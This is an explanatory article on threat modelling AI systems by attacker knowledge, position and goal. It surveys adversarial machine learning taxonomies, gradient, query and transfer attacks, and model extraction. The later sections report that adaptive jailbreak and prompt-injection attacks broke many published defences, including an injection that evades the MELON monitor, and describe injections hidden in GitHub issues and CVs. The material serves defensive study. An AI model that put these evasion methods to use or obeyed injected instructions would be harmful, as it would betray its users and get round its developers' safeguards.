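# Threat modelling AI systems by attacker knowledge, position and goal

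## Threat models and the origin of the three axes

A threat model specifies which attackers a system has to withstand. For an AI system, attackers are described mainly by what they know about the system (attacker knowledge), where they influence it from (attacker position), and what security violation they seek (attacker goal). An attacker may be a user who types into the system, a stranger who puts text on a web page for the system to read, or a supplier who tampers with a component before anyone installs it. These attackers need different skills and access, and a defence that stops one may do nothing about the others. Researchers have sorted attacks on machine learning along similar axes since at least 2006.

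### Why a security claim needs an attacker

Suppose a vendor sells an assistant that answers employees' questions and summarises their incoming mail, and tells a buyer that the model is secure. The vendor's testers spent a month typing hostile requests into the chat window, and the assistant refused them all. That is decent evidence about a hostile employee, but no evidence about an outsider who hides instructions for the assistant in an email, or about someone who altered the model before the vendor downloaded it. And if the testers had only the chat window, they could not have tried attacks that require a copy of the model. "Secure" could refer to any of these cases, so the buyer cannot check the claim until the vendor names an attacker.

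In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) define a system's security relative to the adversarial goals and capabilities that its designers set out to resist. Their example is a network intrusion detector, a program that watches traffic and flags attacks. An insider may have access to the detector's model, while an eavesdropper sees only recorded traffic. Both face the same system with the same points of entry, but the insider is strictly the stronger attacker. A detector that resists the insider will also resist an eavesdropper with the same goal, but resisting the eavesdropper does not guarantee resisting the insider.

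Cryptographers have worked like this for decades. Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998), in *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, treated every definition of secure encryption as a pair made up of a goal and an attack model, an idea they credited to the cryptographer Moni Naor. They considered two goals:

- Indistinguishability (IND) holds if an attacker who has a ciphertext can learn nothing about the message inside it.
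- Non-malleability (NM) holds if the attacker cannot turn that ciphertext into a different one whose message bears a meaningful relation to the original, such as x + 1 where the original was x.

On the other axis they put three attacks of increasing strength. In a chosen-plaintext attack (CPA) the attacker can encrypt any message she likes, which anybody with the public key can do. In a non-adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA1) she can also use a decryption device, but only until she receives the ciphertext she has to break. In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack (CCA2) she keeps the device afterwards and may feed it anything except that one ciphertext. The combinations

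{IND, NM} × {CPA, CCA1, CCA2}

give six notions of security. For every pair of notions Bellare and colleagues then proved either that a scheme with the one must have the other, or that some scheme has the one and lacks the other (assuming that any scheme has the first at all). IND-CCA2 turns out to imply the remaining five. IND-CCA1, on the other hand, does not even imply NM-CPA: a scheme can hide messages from an attacker who has temporary use of a decryption device and still let an attacker with nothing but the public key tamper with them. This matters outside the proofs too. Bellare and colleagues cite a result by Daniel Bleichenbacher, who showed that RSA PKCS #1, a popular encryption scheme of the time, fails IND-CCA1, and who described a popular protocol in which the failure causes problems.

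Researchers can define security for machine learning by pairing a goal with an attack, but so far they lack the proofs to go with those definitions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms, and that researchers have begun to prove limits on what some common defences can achieve. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work. Evidence that a defence withstands one attacker still applies to any strictly weaker attacker, but there is usually no basis for extending it to other kinds of attacker, so a vendor needs separate evidence for each.

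### The parts of an AI system

An attacker's options depend on which parts of the system they can reach, and this differs between the two broad families of AI. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a spam filter does. Generative AI produces new content, such as text or images, that resembles the data it learned from. Large language models are generative, and a vendor's product built on one usually has all of the parts below.

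| Part | What it is | Whose content or code it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns | Website owners, data suppliers, paid annotators, sometimes customers |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour | The model's developer, and anyone who trains it further or redistributes it |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede the user's input | The developer of the application |
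| Context window | All the text that the model receives when it produces a response | Everyone whose text the software puts there |
| Retrieved documents | Web pages, emails, files or database records that the software fetches for the model | The authors of those documents |
| Tools | Functions that the model can call, such as web search, sending mail or running code | The tools' developers, and strangers whose text comes back in the results |
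| Surrounding software | The code that assembles the context, stores memory, checks permissions and acts on the model's output | The vendor and its software suppliers |

The context window combines input from several of the other parts. A conventional program can keep its commands separate from the data it processes, but a language model receives the system prompt, the user's question and a retrieved web page as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which words are instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user.

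An attack on a language model can do more harm when the model has tools. An agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools. At each step, the surrounding software runs the function that the model's output selects and adds the result to the context for the next step. A sentence in a retrieved document can therefore influence what the model writes, and so change which email the software sends or which code it runs. Even without tools, software may insert the model's output into a web page or build a command from it, and an attacker who can influence the output can then reach the systems that process it.

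AI systems also run on ordinary servers protected by passwords, so a buyer has to worry about attacks on that layer as well as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues cover only the second kind and leave the first to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

### From intrusion detectors to language models

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) presented the first taxonomy in this line, which covered predictive AI. It classified attacks along three axes, using an intrusion detector that learns from network traffic as its running example. The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training process through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and probe the finished system for information. The second, specificity, runs from targeted attacks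 on one point to indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker accepts any mistake by the detector. The third, security violation, separates integrity attacks, which get an intrusion through as normal traffic, from availability attacks, which cause so many false positives and false negatives that the detector becomes unusable.

Two values on each axis give eight combinations. For example, a causative, targeted integrity attack trains the detector to ignore one chosen exploit. A causative availability attack might make the detector reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator switches it off, leaving the attacker with no detector to evade. Barreno and colleagues also drew up a matching table of defences, which included limiting the complexity of the learned model to counter causative attacks and hiding information to counter exploratory ones. They called this part of their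 work speculative, but the grid was intended from the start to help decide where to put defences as well as to classify attacks.

Barreno and colleagues discussed attacker knowledge in 2006 but did not make it one of their three axes. They assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, which they described as standard security practice. They argued that an attacker who does not know what type of boundary the detector draws between normal and hostile traffic might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the whole input space, while one who knows the algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes. Knowledge is a good candidate for its own axis because it can change the difficulty of an attack by that much.

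Papernot and colleagues built a threat model from the attack surface, the attacker's capabilities and the attacker's goals. Capabilities included both the actions and the information available to the attacker. They also widened the view from the learning algorithm to the whole chain around it, in which sensors or databases collect the input, software processes it, the model produces an output, and another system acts on that output. In a table of published attacks on trained models, they classified each attack by the attacker's knowledge of the model and access to its input. The access category partly describes the attacker's position, because some attackers could reach the model only through the chain that feeds it. For example, one team printed patterns on eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system misidentify the wearer, who never touched the image file.

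The NIST taxonomy separates what earlier authors had bundled together. NIST published a version in January 2024 and finalised the guidelines in March 2025 with a restructured treatment of generative AI; they are voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack along five dimensions:

1. the type of AI system, predictive or generative;
2. the stage of the life cycle at which the attack takes place, such as training or deployment;
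3. the attacker's goals, in terms of the system property they want to violate (availability, integrity or privacy, with misuse as a fourth for generative systems);
4. the attacker's capabilities and access;
5. the attacker's knowledge, from full (white-box) through partial (grey-box) to little or none (black-box).

Position, which is not on this list, comes from how the chapter on generative AI divides its subject into supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's primary user. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the system will read, and the primary user is often the victim. A supply-chain attack works through the data, models, plugins and other components from which developers build the system. These three positions correspond fairly well to the four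 capabilities that Vassilev and colleagues list for attackers of generative systems. Query access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs, belongs to the direct position. Resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will receive, belongs to the indirect one. Control over training data and control over the model mostly belong to the supply chain.

"Mostly" is needed because of cases such as fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a finished model further on their own examples. Some developers sell this as a service, and a customer can use it to remove the model's refusals. That customer has control over the model without being a supplier.

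Someone assessing a particular product can reduce the five dimensions to three without losing much. The product fixes the type of system, and the attacker's position largely determines the life-cycle stage, since supply-chain attackers usually act before deployment and attackers in the other two positions act while the system runs. That leaves knowledge, goal and capability, with position standing in for capability. Position is a coarse substitute, because two users in the same direct position can have quite different capabilities if one receives only text and the other also receives the probabilities the model assigned to each word.

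Spam filters show why the attacker's position mattered less in 2006. They have always processed messages from strangers, so in a sense the indirect attacker is as old as the field. But when a filter read a hostile message, the worst immediate result was that the message went to the wrong folder. If an agent with access to the user's mailbox has the same message in its context window, the message may cause it to forward the user's mail.

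The wording of the three axes used here appears in a 2026 Bugcrowd blog post, part of a lecture series with Dr Brumley. The post recommends identifying the attacker by knowledge, position and goal before naming any attacks. Its positions are the three derived above. Its goals are a looser list that includes misclassification, data theft, unauthorised tool use and attacks that exhaust a computing budget. The post also recommends using the axes in vendor questionnaires and claims that this will reveal risks that generic security assessments miss, but it offers no comparison of questionnaires as evidence. Bugcrowd sells security testing and advertises a new testing product in the same post. The assertion that every attack worth knowing has one point on each axis is also stronger than a questionnaire needs. The formulation is best treated as a handy summary of the older taxonomies, whose content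 does not depend on Bugcrowd's claims.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), a single-author preprint covering 116 papers, uses nearly the same scheme. It describes attackers by position, knowledge and goal, and adds persistence as a fourth dimension. Its three positions are an outsider who can only plant content, a legitimate user who turns malicious, and a supply-chain attacker. This agreement does not independently confirm the scheme, because Chu adapted the diagram of these dimensions from Papernot and colleagues. Chu also observes that the actors around an agent cannot be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong, unlike the three attacks on encryption. A malicious operator and a malicious supplier expose different parts of the system, and protecting against one does not protect against the other.

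Sources that use the same axes can also label the same attack differently. GCG, a well-known attack, uses an automated search to find a string of characters that, when appended to a forbidden request, makes a language model comply. Chu classifies it as an attack on integrity by an external attacker. Vassilev and colleagues discuss such optimised suffixes under direct prompting, mainly as a means to misuse. Two vendors could fill in the same three fields for the same attack and give a buyer different answers because they drew the categories differently.

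## What the attacker knows

Labels for attacker knowledge vary between sources. Vassilev and colleagues describe a white-box attacker as one who "operates with full knowledge about the ML system", including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer chooses before training). A black-box attacker has "minimal, and sometimes no knowledge at all", but can often query the system. A grey-box attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters (the weights), or have the parameters but not the training data.

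Attackers often have a model's weights without its training data, because some developers publish the weights (an open-weight model) and keep the data private. Under a strict reading of the NIST definition, everyone who downloads such a model is a grey-box attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls an attacker white-box if they have the architecture and parameters and can observe the model's internal states, even without the training data. Researchers also disagree about confidence scores, the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) classes an attacker who sees these scores as grey-box, while Vassilev and colleagues class the same attacker as black-box. If a vendor reports only that its testers worked "black-box",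 a buyer cannot tell whether they saw the scores or only the answers.

### The components of knowledge

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, avoid much of this trouble by writing attacker knowledge as a tuple, an ordered list with one entry for each thing the attacker might know:

κ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data. X is the feature set, meaning the measurements of an input that the model receives. The learning algorithm is f, together with the objective it minimises during training, and w stands for the parameters that come out of training. A white-box attacker has all four. A hat marks each component that the attacker lacks and has to replace with a substitute, so the black-box attacker in this notation is

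κ̂ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ)

This attacker collects similar data, picks a learning algorithm and trains a model to get substitute parameters. X has no hat because Demontis and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features. That is reasonable for images, where the features are pixels, but less clearly so for a malware detector, whose developer chooses which properties of a file to measure and has no reason to publish the list. Their black-box attacker also cannot query the target, which they consider the most realistic case. Many other papers give a black-box attacker as many queries as the experiment requires.

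Four entries are enough for a classifier, but an attacker targeting a product built on a language model may also know details such as the system prompt, the tools and the format in which the model calls them, and any filters that inspect the input or output. For attacks on agents, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) separates access to the model from instance knowledge, which is knowledge of the exact task the user will give the agent, along with details such as file names and addresses. An attacker with instance knowledge can tailor the attack to that task, while one without it has to write a single text that works across many tasks. The two are independent. A colleague of the victim, for example, may know the victim's calendar very well and know nothing about the model.

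### Knowing, querying and changing

An attacker's knowledge of a system is distinct from their access to it. An attacker may know which public model a company uses without being able to reach the company's copy, or may be able to query a system without knowing anything about how it works. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists knowledge and access separately. It also divides query access into score-based access, where the attacker sees the probabilities, and decision-based access, where the attacker sees only the final answer.

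Attacks differ in the knowledge and access they require. An attacker who uses gradients against a finished classifier needs complete knowledge and the ability to submit the crafted input. An attacker who estimates gradients from scores needs only a general idea of the model's task and the ability to query the model for scores. An insider who has read every design document but cannot submit an input to the model poses little threat through either attack.

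The ability to change a model is separate from knowledge of it. A customer with a fine-tuning interface can change a model's behaviour without seeing its weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model sees all its weights and can alter them, but only in their own copy, not in the vendor's running system.

| Attacker | Knows | Can query | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public using a chat product | Whatever the answers give away | The vendor's system, usually as text only | Nothing |
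| Customer with a fine-tuning interface | Little about the weights | The model, before and after fine-tuning | Their own fine-tuned version |
| Anyone, if the vendor runs an open-weight model unaltered | Architecture and weights | Their own copy without limit, and the vendor's system if it is public | Their own copy |
| Thief with the vendor's private weights | Architecture and weights, including the vendor's own training | Their own copy without limit | Their own copy |

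In the last two rows, the attacker can practise the attack in private. A vendor can limit queries to its own service or watch them for signs of an attack, but it can't see queries sent to a private copy.

### Gradients, queries and substitutes

Attackers have three main ways to build an input that makes a model err, and a small example can show all of them. Suppose a filter turns each message into three numbers and computes a score:

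score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.1

The filter blocks a message when its score is above zero. A message with the values (0.5, 0.7, 0.2) scores 0.3, so the filter blocks it.

A white-box attacker reads the weights (2, −1, 0.5) directly. These weights are also the gradient of the score, which is how fast the score changes as each input changes. The attacker moves each input by 0.1 against the sign of its weight, so the first and third go down and the second goes up. The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35 to −0.05, and the message passes. Each change is small, but all three lower the score, so their effects add up. With thousands of inputs, each change can be far smaller.

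This is the fast gradient sign method. For a general model, Rosenberg and colleagues write the change to the input as r = ε · sign(∇ₓLoss), where ε is the step size and the loss measures how far the model is from a given answer. The attacker adds r to move the model away from that answer, or subtracts r to move the model towards it. A neural network is not linear, so its gradient differs from point to point. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and bring the input back within the permitted range if it falls outside.

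Gradients are harder to use on text because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount. The GCG attack computes gradients for the tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, but uses them only to suggest replacements. It then tries the suggestions on the model and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues report that optimising a 20-token suffix usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total.

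An attacker without the weights can search by querying the filter instead. If the filter returns exact scores, four queries are enough to recover it completely. The input (0, 0, 0) returns −0.1, which is the offset. The inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) return 1.9, −1.1 and 0.4, and subtracting the offset from each leaves 2, −1 and 0.5. The attacker then takes the same step as the white-box attacker. For a nonlinear model, the attacker estimates the gradient near the current input by moving each value up and down by a small amount h and dividing the difference in score by 2h. That takes two queries per input value, so an image with 150,000 colour values would need 300,000 queries for a single gradient estimate. Researchers have since found much more efficient searches, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier.

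If the filter returns only "blocked" or "passed", the attacker can start from the blocked message and change one input at a time until the answer flips. It flips when the first input falls by 0.15, the second rises by 0.3, or the third falls by 0.6. A larger weight means a shorter distance, so the inverses of these distances give the weights in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. By halving the search interval each time, the attacker can locate each flip to within a thousandth in about ten queries. Finding which way to move the inputs takes a few more, for a total of about 34 queries instead of four. The attacker cannot learn the overall scale of the weights, because doubling every weight and the offset would change no decision, but does not need it.

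The third approach is a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds the attack on a substitute model and then uses it against the target. Suppose the attacker trains a filter on similar messages and gets the weights (1.5, −0.8, 0.1). These have the same signs as the real weights, though not the same sizes, so the same 0.1 step works against the real filter without querying it first. If the substitute's third weight were −0.1, the attacker would move the third input the wrong way. The true score would then fall by only 0.25, to 0.05, and the attack would fail, although a step of 0.13 would succeed even with the wrong sign.

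Demontis and colleagues derive three factors that govern transfer, and the first two are visible in this example. The first is the size of the target's gradients, because a model whose score changes steeply is easier to push across its decision boundary, however the attacker found the direction. The second is how well the substitute's gradients line up with the target's. The third is the variance of the substitute's loss. A very complex substitute has an irregular loss surface, so the attacker may find a weak point that only that substitute has. Simpler models therefore often make better substitutes. Demontis and colleagues also build attacks that the substitute misclassifies with as much confidence as possible, since these tend to transfer better than attacks that barely cross the boundary, much as the 0.13 step still worked despite an error that made the 0.1 step fail.

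### How attackers learn more

A vendor cannot assume that an attacker who starts with black-box access will never learn more about the system. Many products run on a public base model, and an attacker who works out which one has most of the architecture and weights, even if the vendor has trained the model further. An attacker can also get a model to reveal its system prompt, which Vassilev and colleagues list as a separate attack called prompt extraction. Thieves can take the weights through a conventional break-in. Bitton and colleagues count this among the ways of extracting a model, although the theft itself does not involve machine learning.

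Model extraction usually means recovering a model's parameters, or a working copy of its behaviour, through queries. The four-query attack on the filter is a small example. Tramèr and colleagues extracted models from commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Many of those services returned exact probabilities. If the model is a logistic regression, a simple and widely used classifier, the attacker can convert each probability into a linear score and solve for the weights.

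Language models have far too many parameters to solve for them all this way, but part of the method still works. In its last step, the model multiplies an internal vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The internal vector may have a few thousand entries and the vocabulary a hundred thousand tokens, so the score vectors can vary in only a few thousand directions. An attacker who collects enough score vectors can count these directions to find the model's internal width, and can recover the matrix up to a change of coordinates. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) used this method to extract the final layer of deployed OpenAI models. The attack did not recover the rest of the model, and it relied on an interface that exposed information about token scores.

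Distillation copies a model's behaviour without recovering its weights. The attacker sends the model many prompts and trains another model on the answers. In 2026 AI laboratories reported large-scale distillation campaigns against their models. Outsiders cannot easily check the size of these campaigns, because the laboratories hold the query logs. The laboratories worry mainly about losing their investment, but an attacker can also use the copy as a substitute model for preparing transfer attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a team that did this to a real product. The researchers trained a copy of Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned from it to evade the original.

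### Kerckhoffs's principle and adaptive attacks

Security engineers usually assume that the attacker already knows how a system works, because such knowledge leaks. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Unlike a design, a key is short and easy to replace after a leak. Barreno and colleagues likewise assumed in 2006 that the attacker of a machine learning system knows its learning algorithm.

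The principle fits machine learning imperfectly, since most models have nothing that corresponds to a key. A vendor cannot quickly replace stolen weights, and an attacker who has an old version can probably use it to prepare attacks on the new one. In practice, Kerckhoffs's principle is mainly a reason for evaluators to let the attacker know about the defence. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. An evaluator who does not use one may test a new filter with old attacks, which the filter's developer has probably trained it to recognise.

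Nasr and colleagues found that this was the normal way of testing defences for language models. They took twelve published defences against jailbreaks (direct attacks that get a model to produce output its developer has restricted) and prompt injections, and attacked each with methods tuned to it. They had four families of attack:

- The gradient attack worked much as GCG does. Nasr and colleagues found it unreliable on text.
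- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model proposed attacks, received a score for each, and had its own weights updated to propose better ones.
- The search attack kept a pool of candidates, had a language model mutate them, and retained the best.
- In the human attack, more than 500 people took part in an online competition.

The table gives the share of benchmark cases in which the automated attack succeeded. For Data Sentinel, it instead gives the model's accuracy on a task the attacker substituted for the user's.

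| Defence | Mechanism | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers set off the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% by reinforcement learning, 96% by gradients |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
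| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags hostile text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier flags hostile text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
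| MELON | Compares the agent's tool calls with those in a second, disguised run | 76% without knowledge of the defence, 95% with it |

Most of these defences originally had reported attack success rates near zero. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. The human attackers beat every defence. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

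These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and chose the attack they thought most promising in each case. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, since they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Against the four classifiers, the search attack received the classifier's confidence score, which a vendor could withhold. Even with these limits, the results undermine the original near-zero claims. A buyer who reads a near-zero figure should ask whether the attackers in the test knew about the defence.

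MELON is the most instructive case because Nasr and colleagues attacked it both with and without knowledge of how it works. MELON runs the agent once as normal and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to hidden instructions in the tool output. Without knowledge of this design, the search attack still succeeded in 76% of cases by finding texts that happened to work only in the normal run. With full knowledge, it quickly found a text instructing the model to ignore the hidden instructions if it was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore reduced the attack's success rate but didn't prevent most attacks.

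### When the black-box attack does better

In experiments, attackers with more knowledge sometimes do worse than those with less, even though they should do at least as well. Hofer and colleagues compared a white-box and a black-box attack on agents using AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tools in simulated settings and checks whether it carried out the attacker's action. They paired five user tasks with four attacker tasks in each of four settings, making 80 pairs in total. The settings were an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. The white-box attack was GCG, adapted to place 15 optimised tokens on either side of the attacker's instruction. The black-box attack was TAP, in which one language model writes candidate injections, another scores the agent's responses, and the search keeps the most promising branches.

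Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, was the only model on which TAP and GCG were both run directly. TAP succeeded in 45.2% of test runs and GCG in 24.1%, each using a single text meant to work across many tasks. When the attacker optimised a separate text for each task pair, the figures were 44.6% and 23.0%. TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours per task pair against 1.5 for GCG on the same type of processor.

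Hofer and colleagues then replaced GCG's gradient with random guesses and left the rest of the attack unchanged. In the Slack and workspace settings, the random version succeeded in about 33% of runs and the gradient version in about 25%. The gradients, the only part of the attack that required white-box access, apparently did not help.

Having the weights doesn't put an attacker at a disadvantage, because they can also run TAP on their own copy. A white-box attacker on Qwen3-4B can therefore reach at least 45.2%. The lower figure is for GCG with 800 steps on one graphics processor, and is not a limit on what an attacker with full knowledge can achieve. TAP used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the injections. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote them instead, the success rate of the multi-task version fell from 45.2% to 10.7%. TAP also received the agent's full response and tool calls after every attempt.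 An outsider who sends a victim a single email sees none of that, although they may be able to rehearse on their own account with the same product.

Keeping the weights secret did help against GCG. GPT-5, a frontier model at the time of the experiments, has no public weights, so Hofer and colleagues could only transfer GCG texts to it from open-weight models. These texts succeeded in fewer than 1% of runs, while TAP, which could query GPT-5, reached 4.7% (and more with repeated attempts). They also tried texts that had already worked on Qwen3-4B on other models. Success rates were between about 22% and 36% on larger Qwen models but below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat more exposed, at 7.7% for the multi-task texts. The Qwen results are the relevant ones for a vendor that builds on a public model, because an attacker does not need the vendor's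 exact weights if a closely related model is available for download.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

Years before language-model agents existed, researchers knew that a black-box attack beating a white-box one was a warning sign. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine image-classifier defences that their developers claimed could resist white-box attackers. Seven worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and the seventh partially, within the limits that each defence's developers had set for the attacker.

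The three-input filter shows how such a defence can look strong. Suppose the vendor rounds each input to one decimal place before computing the score. A tiny change to an input usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the score doesn't change and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient attack then has no direction to move in and stops, and the vendor reports that the attack failed. But the message (0.4, 0.8, 0.1) still scores −0.05 and passes, so the vendor has only disabled one way of finding the weakness.

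To get around this, Athalye and colleagues run the model with the rounding but compute the gradient without it. Rounding barely changes the input, so this gradient is a good approximation. If g is the preprocessing step, f is the model that follows it, and g(x) ≈ x, they approximate the gradient of f(g(x)) by the gradient of f at g(x). If a defence adds randomness, they average the gradient over many random draws. For very deep computations whose gradients vanish or explode, they rewrite the input in terms of other variables with usable gradients.

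They also list symptoms that an evaluator can check for. Besides black-box attacks that do better than white-box ones, these include:

- one-step attacks that beat attacks with many steps;
- random sampling that finds errors where gradients find none;
- success rates that do not rise when the attacker may make larger changes;
- attacks that fail to reach 100% when the attacker may change the input without limit.

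The last symptom is especially informative because an attacker with no limit on changes to the image could replace it entirely, so a failure there must be due to a flaw in the attack.

Hofer and colleagues' comparison shows two of these symptoms, since a black-box attack beat GCG and a random search did at least as well as the gradient, but Qwen3-4B had no defence that hid its gradients. Text has the same effect without a defence, because the attacker has to replace one token with another and the gradient describes only very small changes. A vendor who reports that GCG failed against a language model has therefore shown little about what a white-box attacker could do.

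The two defences that did not hide gradients both relied on adversarial training, in which the developer generates attacks during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. A model trained with the better of the two classified 47% of a standard set of small images correctly under attack, while most of the broken defences scored at or close to zero.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

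Many security practitioners doubt that any of this reflects what attackers do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics and that practitioners have therefore given low priority to defences against more sophisticated attacks. In the slides for a 2023 conference talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues report finding no real incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's working detector of phishing pages, including about 9,000 pages from July 2022 on which the detector was uncertain (Vassilev and colleagues, describing the same study, give 4,600). According to Vassilev and colleagues, the 100 adversarial pages identified in that data used tricks such as cropping,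 masking or blurring images, and none used optimisation.

Two further cases support the objection. In a 2021 competition to evade a black-box phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing and needed 320 and 608 queries. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the outermost are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that need many queries. An attack that takes thousands of queries in a laboratory may not get past the first layer of such a system.

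This evidence is weaker for rare, capable attackers than for common ones. An incident database contains what people noticed and reported, and an attacker who evaded a detector by careful optimisation might leave no trace. Apruzzese and colleagues concede this in their slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

White-box tests are also useful even if nobody attacks that way. A defence that withstands the strongest attack possible with full knowledge will also withstand attackers who have the same access but know less, so a vendor need not guess how much any particular attacker knows. Demontis and colleagues therefore describe white-box evaluation as giving an upper bound on the damage. But this depends on the evaluator finding the strongest attack, or one close to it, and GCG's performance on Qwen3-4B shows how far short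 a white-box test can fall. To bound the worst case, an evaluator should run black-box searches and human attackers as well as gradient-based attacks, and take the highest success rate.

An attacker may also be able to do without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows the same search as GCG but picks candidates at random. For language models, Nasr and colleagues' competition suggests that people with patience and some ingenuity do better than any of the automated methods. Real attackers probably do guess, but a vendor can take little comfort from that if guessing works.

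The objection is stronger when it comes to spending money. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave the cost of an attack in dollars, and none of them included the cost of human labour. They argue that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge is still worth having, because such attackers are more common. Nasr and colleagues similarly say that the classifiers they defeated can still block unsophisticated attacks.

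*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't access a deployed detector's gradients and have no interface for querying it, and most defences against gradient attacks take substantial resources to run, so they are hard to justify. This argument is persuasive for a detector that one organisation builds and keeps to itself, but if the detector is a commercial product, an attacker can buy a copy and query it in private.

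## Direct and indirect attacks on a running system

Whatever an attacker knows about a system, they need a way to get input into it. While the system is running, they can do this directly, as its user, or indirectly, through an email, web page or code comment that the system reads while working for someone else. Both attacks can use the same wording, but an indirect attack runs in another user's session and so puts that user's data and permissions at stake.

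*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a product that faces both direct and indirect attackers. It is an assistant for GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. Anyone who can view a project can open an issue, which is a bug report. When the project's owner tags the issue, the assistant reads it and proposes a fix. An outsider who hides instructions in an issue is an indirect attacker, because the owner starts the run. A hostile owner is a direct attacker and can also put files in the project for the assistant to read.

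An attacker can also move between the two positions. An outsider can set up their own project, attack the assistant there as the project's owner, and post whatever works as an issue in someone else's project. Eykholt and colleagues found that this was easy because the assistant returned detailed comments even when an attack failed. A vendor therefore can't assume that an indirect attacker gets only one blind attempt.

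### One channel for instructions and data

Attackers in both positions exploit the weakness described earlier, that nothing reliably separates instructions from data in a model's context window. SQL injection has a similar cause. Suppose a web shop builds a database command by pasting in the customer's surname. A "surname" with the right punctuation ends the value early, and the database runs the rest of the text as a command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately, so the database treats the surname as a value whatever it contains.

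David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), accepts part of this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the CV, so the candidate's data becomes an instruction, much as the surname did.

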